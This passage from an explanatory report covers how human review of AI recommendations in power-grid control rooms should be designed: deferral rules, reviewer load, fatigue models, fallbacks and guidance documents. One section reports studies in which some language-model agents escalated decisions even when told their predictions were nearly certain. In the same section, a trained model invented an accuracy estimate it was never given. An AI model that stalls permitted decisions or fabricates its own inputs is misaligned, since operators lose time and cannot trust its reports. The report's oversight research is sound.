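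When the researchers repeated the comparison on 12 other prediction models, the richer risk model had a lower cost than the simple rule on six. It also cut the cost for a deliberately overconfident model from 1.478 to 0.566. Most of its advantage seems to come from correcting the probabilities, because a recalibrated rule that used only the prediction model's answer and confidence did about as well on average. I expect a utility to gain more from calibrating its tool's confidence than from adding signals.

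The second row of the table matters most for deciding whether to have review at all. Changing the automatic cutoff removed more than three-quarters of the cost without any reviewer. A utility that compares operator review only with an AI at its default setting will overstate what the operators contribute.

### How accurate does the reviewer have to be?

Review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the escalated cases. With the richer risk model, the AI was right on 93.05% of those cases. In simulations, a 90% accurate reviewer lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while a 95% accurate reviewer raised it to 93.6%.

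The break-even is as high as 93% apparently because the model was right on most of the days sent to review, even though escalated cases are supposed to be the ones it finds hard. The reported costs imply that the rule sent about 532 days to review, including all 30 of the model's misses but only seven of its 58 false alarms, and that the model was right on the other 495. With the cost of a miss set at 100, it was worth checking hundreds of correct answers to find the 30 misses.

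A reviewer whose accuracy is below the break-even can still save money. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the cost was 1.994 a day, or 1.563 when the rule took the reviewer's accuracy into account. Both are well below the 2.63 for the model acting alone, because the reviewer still caught most of the misses, but far above the 0.596 for the adjusted automatic cutoff. If the escalated cases stay the same, cost rises in proportion to the reviewer's error rate, so even a 95% accurate reviewer would have brought the richer model's cost to about 0.80.

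These reviewers were simulated, and they erred at the same rate on easy and hard cases. Real reviewers probably err more on the hard ones. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions instead of assuming it.

At the ten other river stations, the AI was outside its training range. The software raised the estimated chance of error to at least 50% for any day unlike the training data, and the distance check flagged every day at these stations. With a perfect reviewer, a 50% chance of error is enough to escalate any case in which the loss from an error is more than twice the loss from a review. The policy therefore sent every day to review, for a loss of exactly one review a day. That was the lowest loss at eight stations. At the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers, a learned deferral rule had a lower loss.

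The result depended on perfect reviewers with unlimited time. When the researchers had a 95% accurate reviewer review exactly half the days, the average cost was 1.773, compared with 1.778 for the simple confidence rule and 1.865 with no review. With an 80% accurate reviewer, another policy was better at every review rate they tried. The check could detect unfamiliar conditions, but it could not identify the days when the model was wrong. A utility in this position needs local data to recalibrate the tool, because it cannot review everything indefinitely.

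### When to automate and when to assist

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true.

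The researchers then plotted human accuracy against the AI's probability. When the AI was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, people would have done better by copying it, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. People and the AI were equally accurate when the AI's probability was 33% or 69%, so the best policy was to automate cases outside that range and send those within it to people. This is Mozannar and Sontag's rule applied with measured reviewer accuracy, since the study counted all errors equally and did not account for people's time.

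A second experiment, with new participants and 80,000 judgements, tested five policies. The table adds the AI's accuracy when it decides every case.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
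| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The last policy performed best, as predicted from the first experiment, but the 0.2-point gain from showing people the AI's probability was not statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well. Average human time per statement also fell from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

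Assistance was more useful where a person has to make every decision, as a utility may require for load shedding. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact probability. Other researchers now treat the choice of what information to give as part of the rule. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies systems in which the human always decides and the software chooses what to disclose. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the software chooses both the expert and the information that expert receives.

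People add less to accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used the human accuracy they had already measured to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, with web access. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and would be more accurate than full automation by 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. If people decided every case with the AI's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. The researchers also checked 20 disagreements with the answer key and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so some of the remaining errors are not the AI's.

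A control room should not copy the 33% and 69% cutoffs, because the participants were amateurs and a missed overload causes far greater losses than a false alarm. The method would transfer better, since a utility could record its own operators' decisions alongside the AI's probabilities and find the probabilities at which relying on either would lead to equal expected losses, at least for frequent decisions.

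### Letting an AI agent set its own threshold

A language-model agent may itself decide when to ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models a series of decisions, such as loan approvals, together with an estimate of how accurate a prediction would be. They found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini did so at 53%, and GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, at 91%. Two others tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%.

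If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a recommendation should go to an operator when it is less than 75% likely to be correct. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small model trained to calculate the expected cost step by step was right almost every time, but when it wasn't given an accuracy estimate, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do this arithmetic and apply the same threshold every time, but the utility still needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability that each recommendation is correct.

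### Disputed costs and rare failures

Deciding whether to escalate often doesn't require an exact cost for a blackout, which nobody can give. If a recommendation has a 2% chance of error and the reviewer is reliable, review is worthwhile when the error would cost more than 50 reviews. Two managers who put that cost at 500 and 5,000 reviews can therefore agree to escalate. Yu and colleagues tried costs for a miss from 1 to 500. The richer risk model's review rate rose from 1.7% to 44%, but it had already reached 44% at a cost of 100, so a dispute about higher figures would not have changed the rate. A dispute over whether the cost was 5 or 10 would have mattered, because review increased total costs at 5 and reduced them at 10.

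*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown in practice. One method it describes limits the share of cases that a system may decline to classify, which suits a control room where operators' time is the main constraint.

Another approach is to sort actions into tiers by consequence. A utility might automate switching it can reverse within minutes, apply the cost rule to actions that leave customers on a single supply line, and send all load shedding to an operator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for AI agents, which escalate if confidence is below a cutoff, the action is irreversible, or it would exceed a spending limit. An irreversible action then goes to a person however confident the agent is. Tiers are easy to explain and audit, but crude. Trivial cases go to review along with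 serious ones, and many small actions in a low tier can add up to a large effect.

The probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate. A utility can collect evidence through a shadow trial, in which the tool makes recommendations from live data but nobody acts on them. If 299 independent recommendations contain no errors, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If missing an error is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, the threshold for sending a recommendation to an operator is a 0.1% risk of error, and engineers need about 3,000 error-free recommendations to show that the rate is below it. A busy tool could produce that many routine switching recommendations in a few months, but load shedding is too rare for this. Results from calm days are also weak evidence of how the tool will perform in storms, so a successful trial might justify automating routine switching while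 load shedding stays with the operator.

A utility that uses an engineering margin does not need a precise probability. Suppose the tool's predictions of a line's loading ratio were never wrong by more than 0.05 during the trial. The utility could double that figure to 0.10 to allow for conditions the trial did not cover, and escalate any switch with a predicted ratio above 0.90. The doubling is a judgement, and a larger margin means more false flags.

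Another weakness of shadow trials is that when the operator chooses a different action from the tool's, engineers can only estimate by simulation what the tool's action would have done.

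## How many recommendations can operators review properly?

Suppose the grid tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and ten of them (1%) are bad. The detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, the operator receives 9 bad recommendations and 49.5 sound ones, or about 59 in total. Only 15% of these are bad, because the tool makes 99 sound recommendations for every bad one. At five minutes each, the reviews take nearly five hours a day.

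A better AI would hardly shorten this queue, because the number of false flags depends on the detector and on how many recommendations the tool makes. If only 0.1% of recommendations were bad, the operator would still receive about 51 cases a day, and all but one would be false flags.

### How the load changes with the threshold

The utility can reduce the number of recommendations operators must review by raising the review threshold, so the detector flags only more unusual cases. The table assumes the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound recommendations and one for bad ones, far enough apart to give the 5% and 90% above.

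| Sound ones flagged | Bad ones flagged | Cases a day | Share of cases that are bad | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 5 | 81% | 0.4 hours |
| 1% | 73% | 17 | 42% | 1.4 hours |
| 5% | 90% | 59 | 15% | 4.9 hours |
| 10% | 95% | 109 | 9% | 9.0 hours |
| 20% | 98% | 208 | 5% | 17.3 hours |

Moving from the 5% to the 10% setting adds 50 reviews a day and catches one more bad recommendation every two days, so each additional catch takes more than eight hours of review. For the move from 10% to 20%, each additional catch takes about 26 hours.

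The cost rule in the previous section can show whether a catch is worth that much, but it assigns every review the same cost, even though an extra review also delays the others once the operator is busy.

### Why queues grow sharply

Five hours of work in an eight-hour shift seems to leave plenty of slack, but cases do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average. The average wait before a review starts is then:

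wait = (average review time) × u / (1 − u)

Here u is utilisation, the share of the operator's available time that reviews take up. If all 59 cases arrive in one eight-hour shift, utilisation is 61% and the average wait is about 8 minutes. With 77 cases, utilisation is 80% and the average wait is 20 minutes. With 91 cases, utilisation is 95% and the average wait is 95 minutes, so 18% more work makes the wait nearly five times as long. The 109 cases at the 10% setting need nine hours of review, so the queue would keep growing if that many arrived every shift.

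These are long-run averages, which a queue may not reach within one shift. The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly five minutes. But some cases wait much longer than average. Even at 61% utilisation, about 6% wait more than 30 minutes, the usual deadline for correcting the most serious breaches, so urgent cases have to go to the front of the queue.

If running the grid leaves the operator four hours for review, 59 cases are too many. Flags also arrive together when something goes wrong. If the tool makes 100 recommendations during one hour of a storm, the 16.7% false-alarm rate that Bahi and Masrur found alongside corrupted data would produce about 17 false flags, which would take 83 minutes to review.

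### What process plants learned from alarm floods

Process plants have had the same problem with alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed several units that morning. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how the plant kept pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped into the flare line, which was not designed for it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded about five hours after the trouble began. Two operators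 faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997.

HSE lists other causes of the accident besides the alarms, including poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, control screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down. But an operator with time to think might have asked where the liquid was going.

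Two documents now guide alarm design in process plants. ISA-18.2 is a standard that ISA, the International Society of Automation, first issued in 2009. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together benchmarks from the 2016 edition of the standard and the third edition of the guide:

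| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, stable plant | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | – |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, an operator may be able to respond to ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

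The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on how long an operator takes to handle an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, act, and see the process recover before being ready for another alarm. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that only about a third of 37 consoles studied in refineries and petrochemical plants met the target in normal operation.

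### What carries over to AI recommendations

A utility should measure review load over short periods, as plants do with alarms. The daily average doesn't show how many cases arrive in the storm hour, even if 59 cases in 24 hours, or about one every 25 minutes, looks manageable. The utility should also count alarms and escalated recommendations together, since both take the same operator's time. An operator whose console already receives an alarm every ten minutes has little time for reviews.

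Utilities can also look for "bad actors", the term for alarms that repeat often and needlessly. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to fix these first because a few of them can cause much of the load. A utility could group its false flags by the rule that raised them. If one outdated limit on a substation causes a third of the false flags, correcting it removes 16 or 17 cases a day without changing the threshold anywhere else.

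The alarm rate does not apply directly to AI recommendations. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A high-temperature alarm can have a prepared response, such as opening a cooling valve. When an AI tool recommends shedding 500 megawatts, the operator has to work out whether the recommendation is right, which may take much longer than five minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre also tells other industries to recalibrate its figures.

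How much false flags harm attention is less clear. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton asked people to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of a stream, with a new item every one, four or eight seconds. Speed affected their performance, but the share of targets did not. This suggests that slowing the queue would help more than removing false flags. However, the task was to recognise alarms within seconds, and the airport-screening and mammography studies mentioned earlier point the other way. A utility therefore has reason to reduce both the pace and the number of false flags.

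Even at a manageable pace, operators will miss some bad recommendations. HSE's *Control systems* gives planning figures for operators whose action is part of a safety system. In a well-designed system, they typically fail to act correctly on one demand in ten, and at best on one in 100. At one in ten, the operator would miss about one of the nine bad recommendations in the queue. The detector failed to flag one more, so about two of the day's ten bad recommendations would go ahead. The true number could be higher, because judging a plausible recommendation may be harder than answering an alarm.

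### A model of reviewer fatigue

All these calculations treat the fiftieth review of a shift as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

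With a capacity of 25, reliability is down to 60% at the 45th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, and deliberately included many hard cases. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

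| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer could tire, escalating every action was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them. With a tireless reviewer, it was best to escalate almost everything, because Turan counted letting through the worst kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false flag.

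Turan simulated reviewer fatigue and did not measure it in people. The finding follows from the model's assumption that accuracy falls with each case beyond the reviewer's capacity. Turan regards the shares let through as lower bounds because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. But the model also leaves out breaks, and a reviewer who recovered during one would do better than the simulated reviewer.

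It is also uncertain which actions were dangerous. Turan supplied the labels, and three language models playing different kinds of reviewer gave ratings that agreed only moderately with one another. The "pragmatic" model rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated 45 that way.

The model still shows how much depends on capacity. By Turan's formula, a grid operator with a capacity of 25 reviews a shift would stop 7.3 of the day's ten bad recommendations at the 1% setting, 7.2 at the 5% setting and 5.0 at the 10% setting. Going from 59 cases to 17 therefore wouldn't reduce the number stopped. With a capacity of 50, the 5% setting would be better than the 1% setting, stopping 8.9 instead of 7.3. A utility can't choose between these settings without measuring how its own operators' accuracy changes over a shift.

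### Can a utility hire its way out?

In the same model, if dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions misses about 52% of the dangerous ones. Two such reviewers who split the queue miss about 23%.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that hiring cannot keep up for long when AI makes it cheap to produce more work for reviewers. Naito defines the load as the number of items multiplied by the time each needs, and assumes that it grows by a constant percentage each year, while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers. The load reaches capacity after t years, when:

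(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + a × t)

Here g is the annual growth of the load, s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity. If the load starts at half of capacity and grows by 30% a year, it reaches capacity after 2.6 years without hiring. Adding reviewers equal to 15% of the original staff each year delays this to about 4.7 years. Without further hiring, doubling the staff at the start adds 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds only 11.4. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

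The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. One is that capacity grows by a fixed amount. If capacity grows by a percentage, as the load does, the load overtakes it only if the load grows at a higher rate. Review tools that improve every year could make capacity grow this way. Naito treats AI assistance as a limited boost because a person who is accountable for the result must also verify what an AI checker reports. This objection is good where a person must examine every item, but weaker where a person may audit a sample.

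The growth rate is uncertain too. Naito cites a finding that researchers who adopted language models increased their output of preprints by 24% to 89%. Naito converts this one-time jump into growth of 10% to 27% a year, but the conversion depends on how quickly adoption spreads. Naito also has no direct evidence that the time needed per item is growing. In simulations where it did not grow, a limit on submissions was enough to keep the load within capacity for all 30 years.

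The argument also requires that new submitters can join freely, as applicants to a patent office can. A control room doesn't meet this condition, because the utility decides how many tools it runs and how often they make recommendations. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff for a similar reason. A company where any employee can start more AI agents is closer to the patent office, although its managers can still impose a limit.

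Naito also cites evidence about real reviewers, which matters even where the growth argument fails. When a promotion gives patent examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. No backlog appears, because the examiners keep up by checking less.

### Setting a review budget

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, risk tier and period. Naito suggests finding this limit by plotting daily workload against error rate for each type of task, then setting it below the point where errors begin to rise.

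Suppose an operator has four hours a shift for review, and the utility schedules only 80% of that time, or 192 minutes, to keep waits short. If a load-shedding case takes 15 minutes and a switching case takes four, the operator could review four load-shedding cases and 33 switching cases. Setting aside time for each type prevents a run of minor switching cases from using up the time for load shedding.

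Reid and colleagues would track how long recommendations have been waiting in the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and the override rate, which is the share of reviewed recommendations that operators change or reject. A shrinking queue is a good sign only if the time per case holds steady. When there are more recommendations than operators can review properly, Reid and colleagues would have the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

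The utility can slow down recommendations that are not urgent. It could run its planning tool every hour instead of every five minutes, and during a storm it could pause recommendations that only reduce power losses. It cannot delay a recommendation that responds to an overloaded line, so the pause has to start with low-priority work.

If the utility brings in a second operator, the two should share one queue. In the queueing model above, recommendations wait an average of 45 minutes for an operator who is busy 90% of the time. With two equally busy operators sharing a queue, the average wait is 21 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

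Batching saves time because the operator only has to learn the situation once. If that takes three minutes and reviewing each switching action takes two, reviewing 12 actions separately takes an hour, while reviewing them together takes 27 minutes. The actions should belong to one plan, such as maintaining a single substation, so that the operator can also check how they affect one another. Batching unrelated actions saves little time and makes it easy to approve a bad one along with the rest. Naito lists batch processing with little examination as one sign of an overloaded institution.

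Reid and colleagues would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. If 60% of the flagged cases were reversible switching, automating them would cut review time from 4.9 hours a day to about two. But if bad recommendations were as common among these as among the other flagged cases, the software would carry out more than five bad ones a day. Reversibility helps only if the software can detect the harm and undo the switch before a line overheats or a second fault occurs. Where it can't, the software could reject the flagged switches automatically. The utility would then lose about 30 sound recommendations a day, which may matter little if few of them were urgent.

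## What should happen after a recommendation is escalated?

At 4:00 p.m., the grid tool recommends shedding 500 megawatts of load in the city. A line that supplies the city is carrying 1,120 megawatts against a limit of 1,000, and the utility has until 4:30 to bring it back within the limit. The software escalates the recommendation because the utility reviews any load shed over 100 megawatts. Carrying out a load shed takes time, so the operator has only about ten of those 30 minutes to decide. The utility therefore has to settle the review procedure well in advance.

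### Holding the action and checking the evidence

The system that sends commands to the breakers should first hold the action. Placing the hold there, outside the AI, prevents a faulty AI from releasing its own recommendation. The hold should cover only the load shed and anything that depends on it, because delaying a routine voltage adjustment in another district would achieve nothing.

The operator then sees which limits were crossed and by how much: the line is 12% over its rating, and the recommended load shed is 400 megawatts above the level that triggers review. The screen also shows the predicted result (a loading ratio of 0.92) and the time left to decide. Stewart and colleagues recommend adding a short explanation, for example that the AI changed a voltage regulator's setting because high load had pushed the voltage at a named point past its threshold. Such an explanation is more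 useful than a confidence score of 94% because the operator can check it by looking up the voltage.

Next, the operator checks whether the overload is real, using measurements that did not pass through the tool. Power that enters one end of a line leaves at the other, apart from small losses. If the meter at the far end reads 1,105 megawatts, the overload is almost certainly real. If it reads 870, one of the meters is probably wrong. The operator can find out which by adding up the flows at each substation, where the power going in must equal the power coming out. CISA and its partners count human senses as alternative sensors, which for a grid operator may mean phoning a crew at the substation.

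If the overload is real, the operator looks for a less drastic remedy. Suppose every 100 megawatts of load shed takes 40 megawatts off the line. The tool's plan sheds 500 megawatts, which cuts the flow by 200, to 920. The operator could instead shed 200 megawatts, which takes off 80, and reroute another 100, leaving 940. Both plans meet the limit, but the operator's sheds 300 megawatts less. That plan should go through the same power-flow check as the tool's, because an operator in a hurry can also make a mistake. Calling the neighbouring control room is also worthwhile, because Entergy's and MISO's models differed about rerouting on the day of the New Orleans load shed.

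An operator who rejects the recommendation must say what will happen instead, since the line is still overloaded. If the operator accepts it, the software should repeat its checks just before opening the breakers. By then the recommendation may be eight minutes old, and another line may have failed.

### Who has the authority to decide?

The utility should state in writing how large a load shed the operator on duty may decide on alone. An operator who has to find a manager first could lose most of the ten minutes.

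Above some level of consequence, a second person should join the decision. The utility might require this for load sheds over 300 megawatts or for any that would affect a hospital. If each person misses one bad recommendation in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. But people who work together seldom make independent mistakes. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for nuclear plants, give formulas for this. With what they call high dependence, the chance that the second person also fails is:

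(1 + N) / 2

Here N is the second person's chance of failing when working alone. If N is 0.1, the second person misses 55% of the errors that the first missed, so 5.5% get past both, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. The formula is a planning rule and is not based on measurements of AI review, but it is a reason for the second person to look at the meters before hearing the first person's conclusion.

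Adding a second reviewer also means that more sound recommendations are blocked. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them and either can veto, the pair rejects almost 10%. The utility must also plan for times when the second reviewer can't be reached. In an emergency, the operator should be able to order the fallback without the second reviewer's approval.

### Why silence must not count as approval

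Treating a risky recommendation as approved when nobody objects in time is a serious mistake, even though it is the easiest way to keep a queue moving. The operator may be silent because they are on the telephone, have a frozen screen, or are still comparing meters, none of which is evidence that the recommendation is sound.

Operators are also most likely to leave recommendations unanswered when review is most needed. In the earlier example, nine of the 59 recommendations escalated each day were bad. If a storm leaves the operator unable to answer a third of the 59, about three bad recommendations would take effect without review, and the log would show them as approved. An attacker could cause the same result by flooding the queue with false flags.

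A timer should therefore trigger the fallback, never the AI's recommendation. The time available for review is:

review time = time until the limit must be met − time to carry out the fallback − safety margin

If the deadline is 30 minutes away, a load shed takes 15 minutes and the safety margin is five, the operator has ten minutes to review the recommendation. The 15-minute estimate should come from drills. In New Orleans, Entergy had shed only 75 megawatts 19 minutes after receiving the order, and a utility that needed 19 minutes to shed load would have only six left for review. Because time is so short, the case goes straight to the front of the review queue. If the operator hasn't opened it after two minutes, the software should alert a second person while there is still time to review it.

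The fallback may be a load shed. This is consistent with the rule about silence because engineers approved the load shed in advance, for stated conditions, when they had time to study it. Grids already have this kind of automatic protection. When the frequency of a North American grid falls from its normal 60 hertz to around 59.5, relays begin cutting off blocks of customers without operator approval. The relays follow a fixed rule that engineers have tested, unlike the AI's recommendation, which is new and unreviewed.

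### When doing nothing is dangerous

Many AI systems do nothing if a person doesn't answer. This works when the proposed action is sending an email or deleting a file, because the situation will usually be the same an hour later. But an overloaded power line keeps heating up and sagging while the system waits. If the line touches a tree or its protection equipment disconnects it, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload.

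The best-known example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and did not involve AI. The alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed without the operators' knowledge, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Over the next two hours, the area lost several major power lines. The final report of the US-Canada task force (2004) concluded that the wider blackout could have been prevented if operators had shed about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before one last key line failed.

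Cutting the power can also be the safer default when life is at risk, as in the wildfire shutoffs described earlier. Stewart and colleagues add the case of a woman who climbed onto an energised transformer in Utah, where operators cut off more than 800 homes to protect her. They conclude that a temporary loss of power is preferable to death, severe injury or a wildfire. As a general rule for software this is too simple, since a long outage in a heatwave can itself kill people. The utility needs a separate default for each type of action, as in this illustration:

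| Situation when the timer runs out | Possible fallback |
|---|---|
| Stable grid, optional switch to reduce losses | Leave the grid as it is |
| Overloaded line, approved rerouting plan still valid | Carry out the rerouting |
| Overloaded line, no other remedy in time | Shed a block of load approved in advance |
| AI's data feed has failed | Return to rule-based control |
| Damaged line in extreme fire weather | Switch off the line |

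### Logging the decision and returning to normal

The log should show the decision, the reason for it, the limits the recommendation crossed, and the inputs as they appeared at the time. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from any user or ordinary machine, so that investigators can tell its actions from an operator's. A fallback triggered by the timer also needs its own label. If the software records it as a rejection, the override rate will count cases that operators never saw as ones they examined.

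Operators can't write a full account while a line is overheating. The software can record the readings and times automatically. The operator can choose a short reason, such as "overload confirmed, rerouting available", then add the details before the end of the shift.

To return to normal, the utility reconnects customers in small blocks, because heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once and often push demand on a reconnected circuit above its level before the outage. The operator checks the line again after each block.

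The utility must separately decide when to rely on the AI again. Right after a load shed, the tool may be working from a demand forecast that includes customers who have no power. The utility should keep the tool's recommendations on hold until its inputs match the actual grid and, if the tool was at fault, someone has found out why it went out of range. The conditions for relying on the AI again should be stricter than those for stopping. If the AI loses control at a loading ratio of 1.0 and regains it at 0.99, control could pass back and forth every few minutes. Requiring the ratio to stay below 0.90 for half an hour would prevent this.

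### What the guidance documents recommend

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published the white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* in November 2024. The paper's principle is that an AI system outside its range should defer to a human. Two documents from 2025 also provide for automatic control to take over.

| Document | When the AI should give way | What takes over |
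|---|---|---|
| NERC, November 2024 | It is outside its range | A person |
| Stewart and colleagues, September 2025 | Its output is outside expected bounds or its confidence is low | A person or conservative rule-based control |
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | Its output falls below performance or safety thresholds | Conventional automation or manual control |

The rule-based backup is important because it can act when the operator is busy. Stewart and colleagues also recommend watchdogs, programs that monitor the AI by tracking measures such as the quality of its input data and its processing time. A watchdog could detect that the tool's answers take 40 seconds instead of four, even if every answer looks reasonable. Stewart and colleagues would begin with a shadow trial, then have people approve the tool's actions, and only later allow closed-loop control of specific functions.

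For that last step, they give the example of a tool whose recommendations were correct 99% of the time in the trial. The tool in the previous section, with ten bad recommendations in every 1,000, would meet this standard exactly. Meeting it would be a poor reason to let the tool shed load by itself, since the ten errors might include the most harmful actions. They also suggest that utilities could relax the rule-based checks as trust in the AI grows. This is questionable too, because the checks take few resources to run and the trust will be based mostly on how the AI performs on ordinary days.

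CISA and its partners tell operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. They give no values, which is understandable because no single threshold could suit every dam, water plant and power grid that the guidance covers. In their fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures, they set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs but require only that false alarms be rare. A utility can use its own trial data to set thresholds. For the tool whose predicted loading ratios were off by at most 0.05 in its trial, the software could return to rule-based control after one error above 0.10 or three above 0.05 in a day.

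The 2026 successors also leave the thresholds to the user. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) build on the earlier Idaho advice by asking utilities what a safe state would be for each application, how operators would move to manual control, and how they would know when to intervene. The workbook treats data that are less than 80% complete as a warning sign, but it gives no numerical threshold for escalation.

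The workbook also sorts uses of AI by consequence. It places a tool that optimises switching sequences for planned work in the lowest group, partly because people review the plans extensively before carrying them out. The rating therefore depends on the quality of the review. If reviewers begin approving plans without reading them, the tool belongs in a higher group, and the utility should rate it again.

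*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a later document from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and several of the agencies that worked with CISA, covers AI agents in general. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice that people should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. According to CyberScoop, it says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask.

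An Australian government standard, introduced in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for ways to halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. Software can often be restored from a saved copy, but a grid may have no such state to return to, because the arrangement that was safe at 3:30 may be unsafe at 4:00 if a line has failed in between.

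### The handover problem

All of these documents rely on a person being able to take over, at least as a last resort. Stewart and colleagues compare this to an aircraft autopilot handing control back to the pilots in complex situations, and say the transition must be smooth. Bainbridge's argument about faded skills and missing context suggests it often won't be. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, expects machine-learning tools to help operators decide faster at critical moments, according to its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). If operators come to depend on that help, losing it at such a moment will be especially hard.

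Taking over requires situational awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides this into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. An alarm alerts the operator to an overloaded line, but the operator may still not know why it is overloaded or which line will overload next. Someone who has only been monitoring has to work this out while the overload continues.

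The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go. The automation used no machine learning, but the pilots suddenly received control, as an operator might. This account follows the July 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 a.m., probably after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

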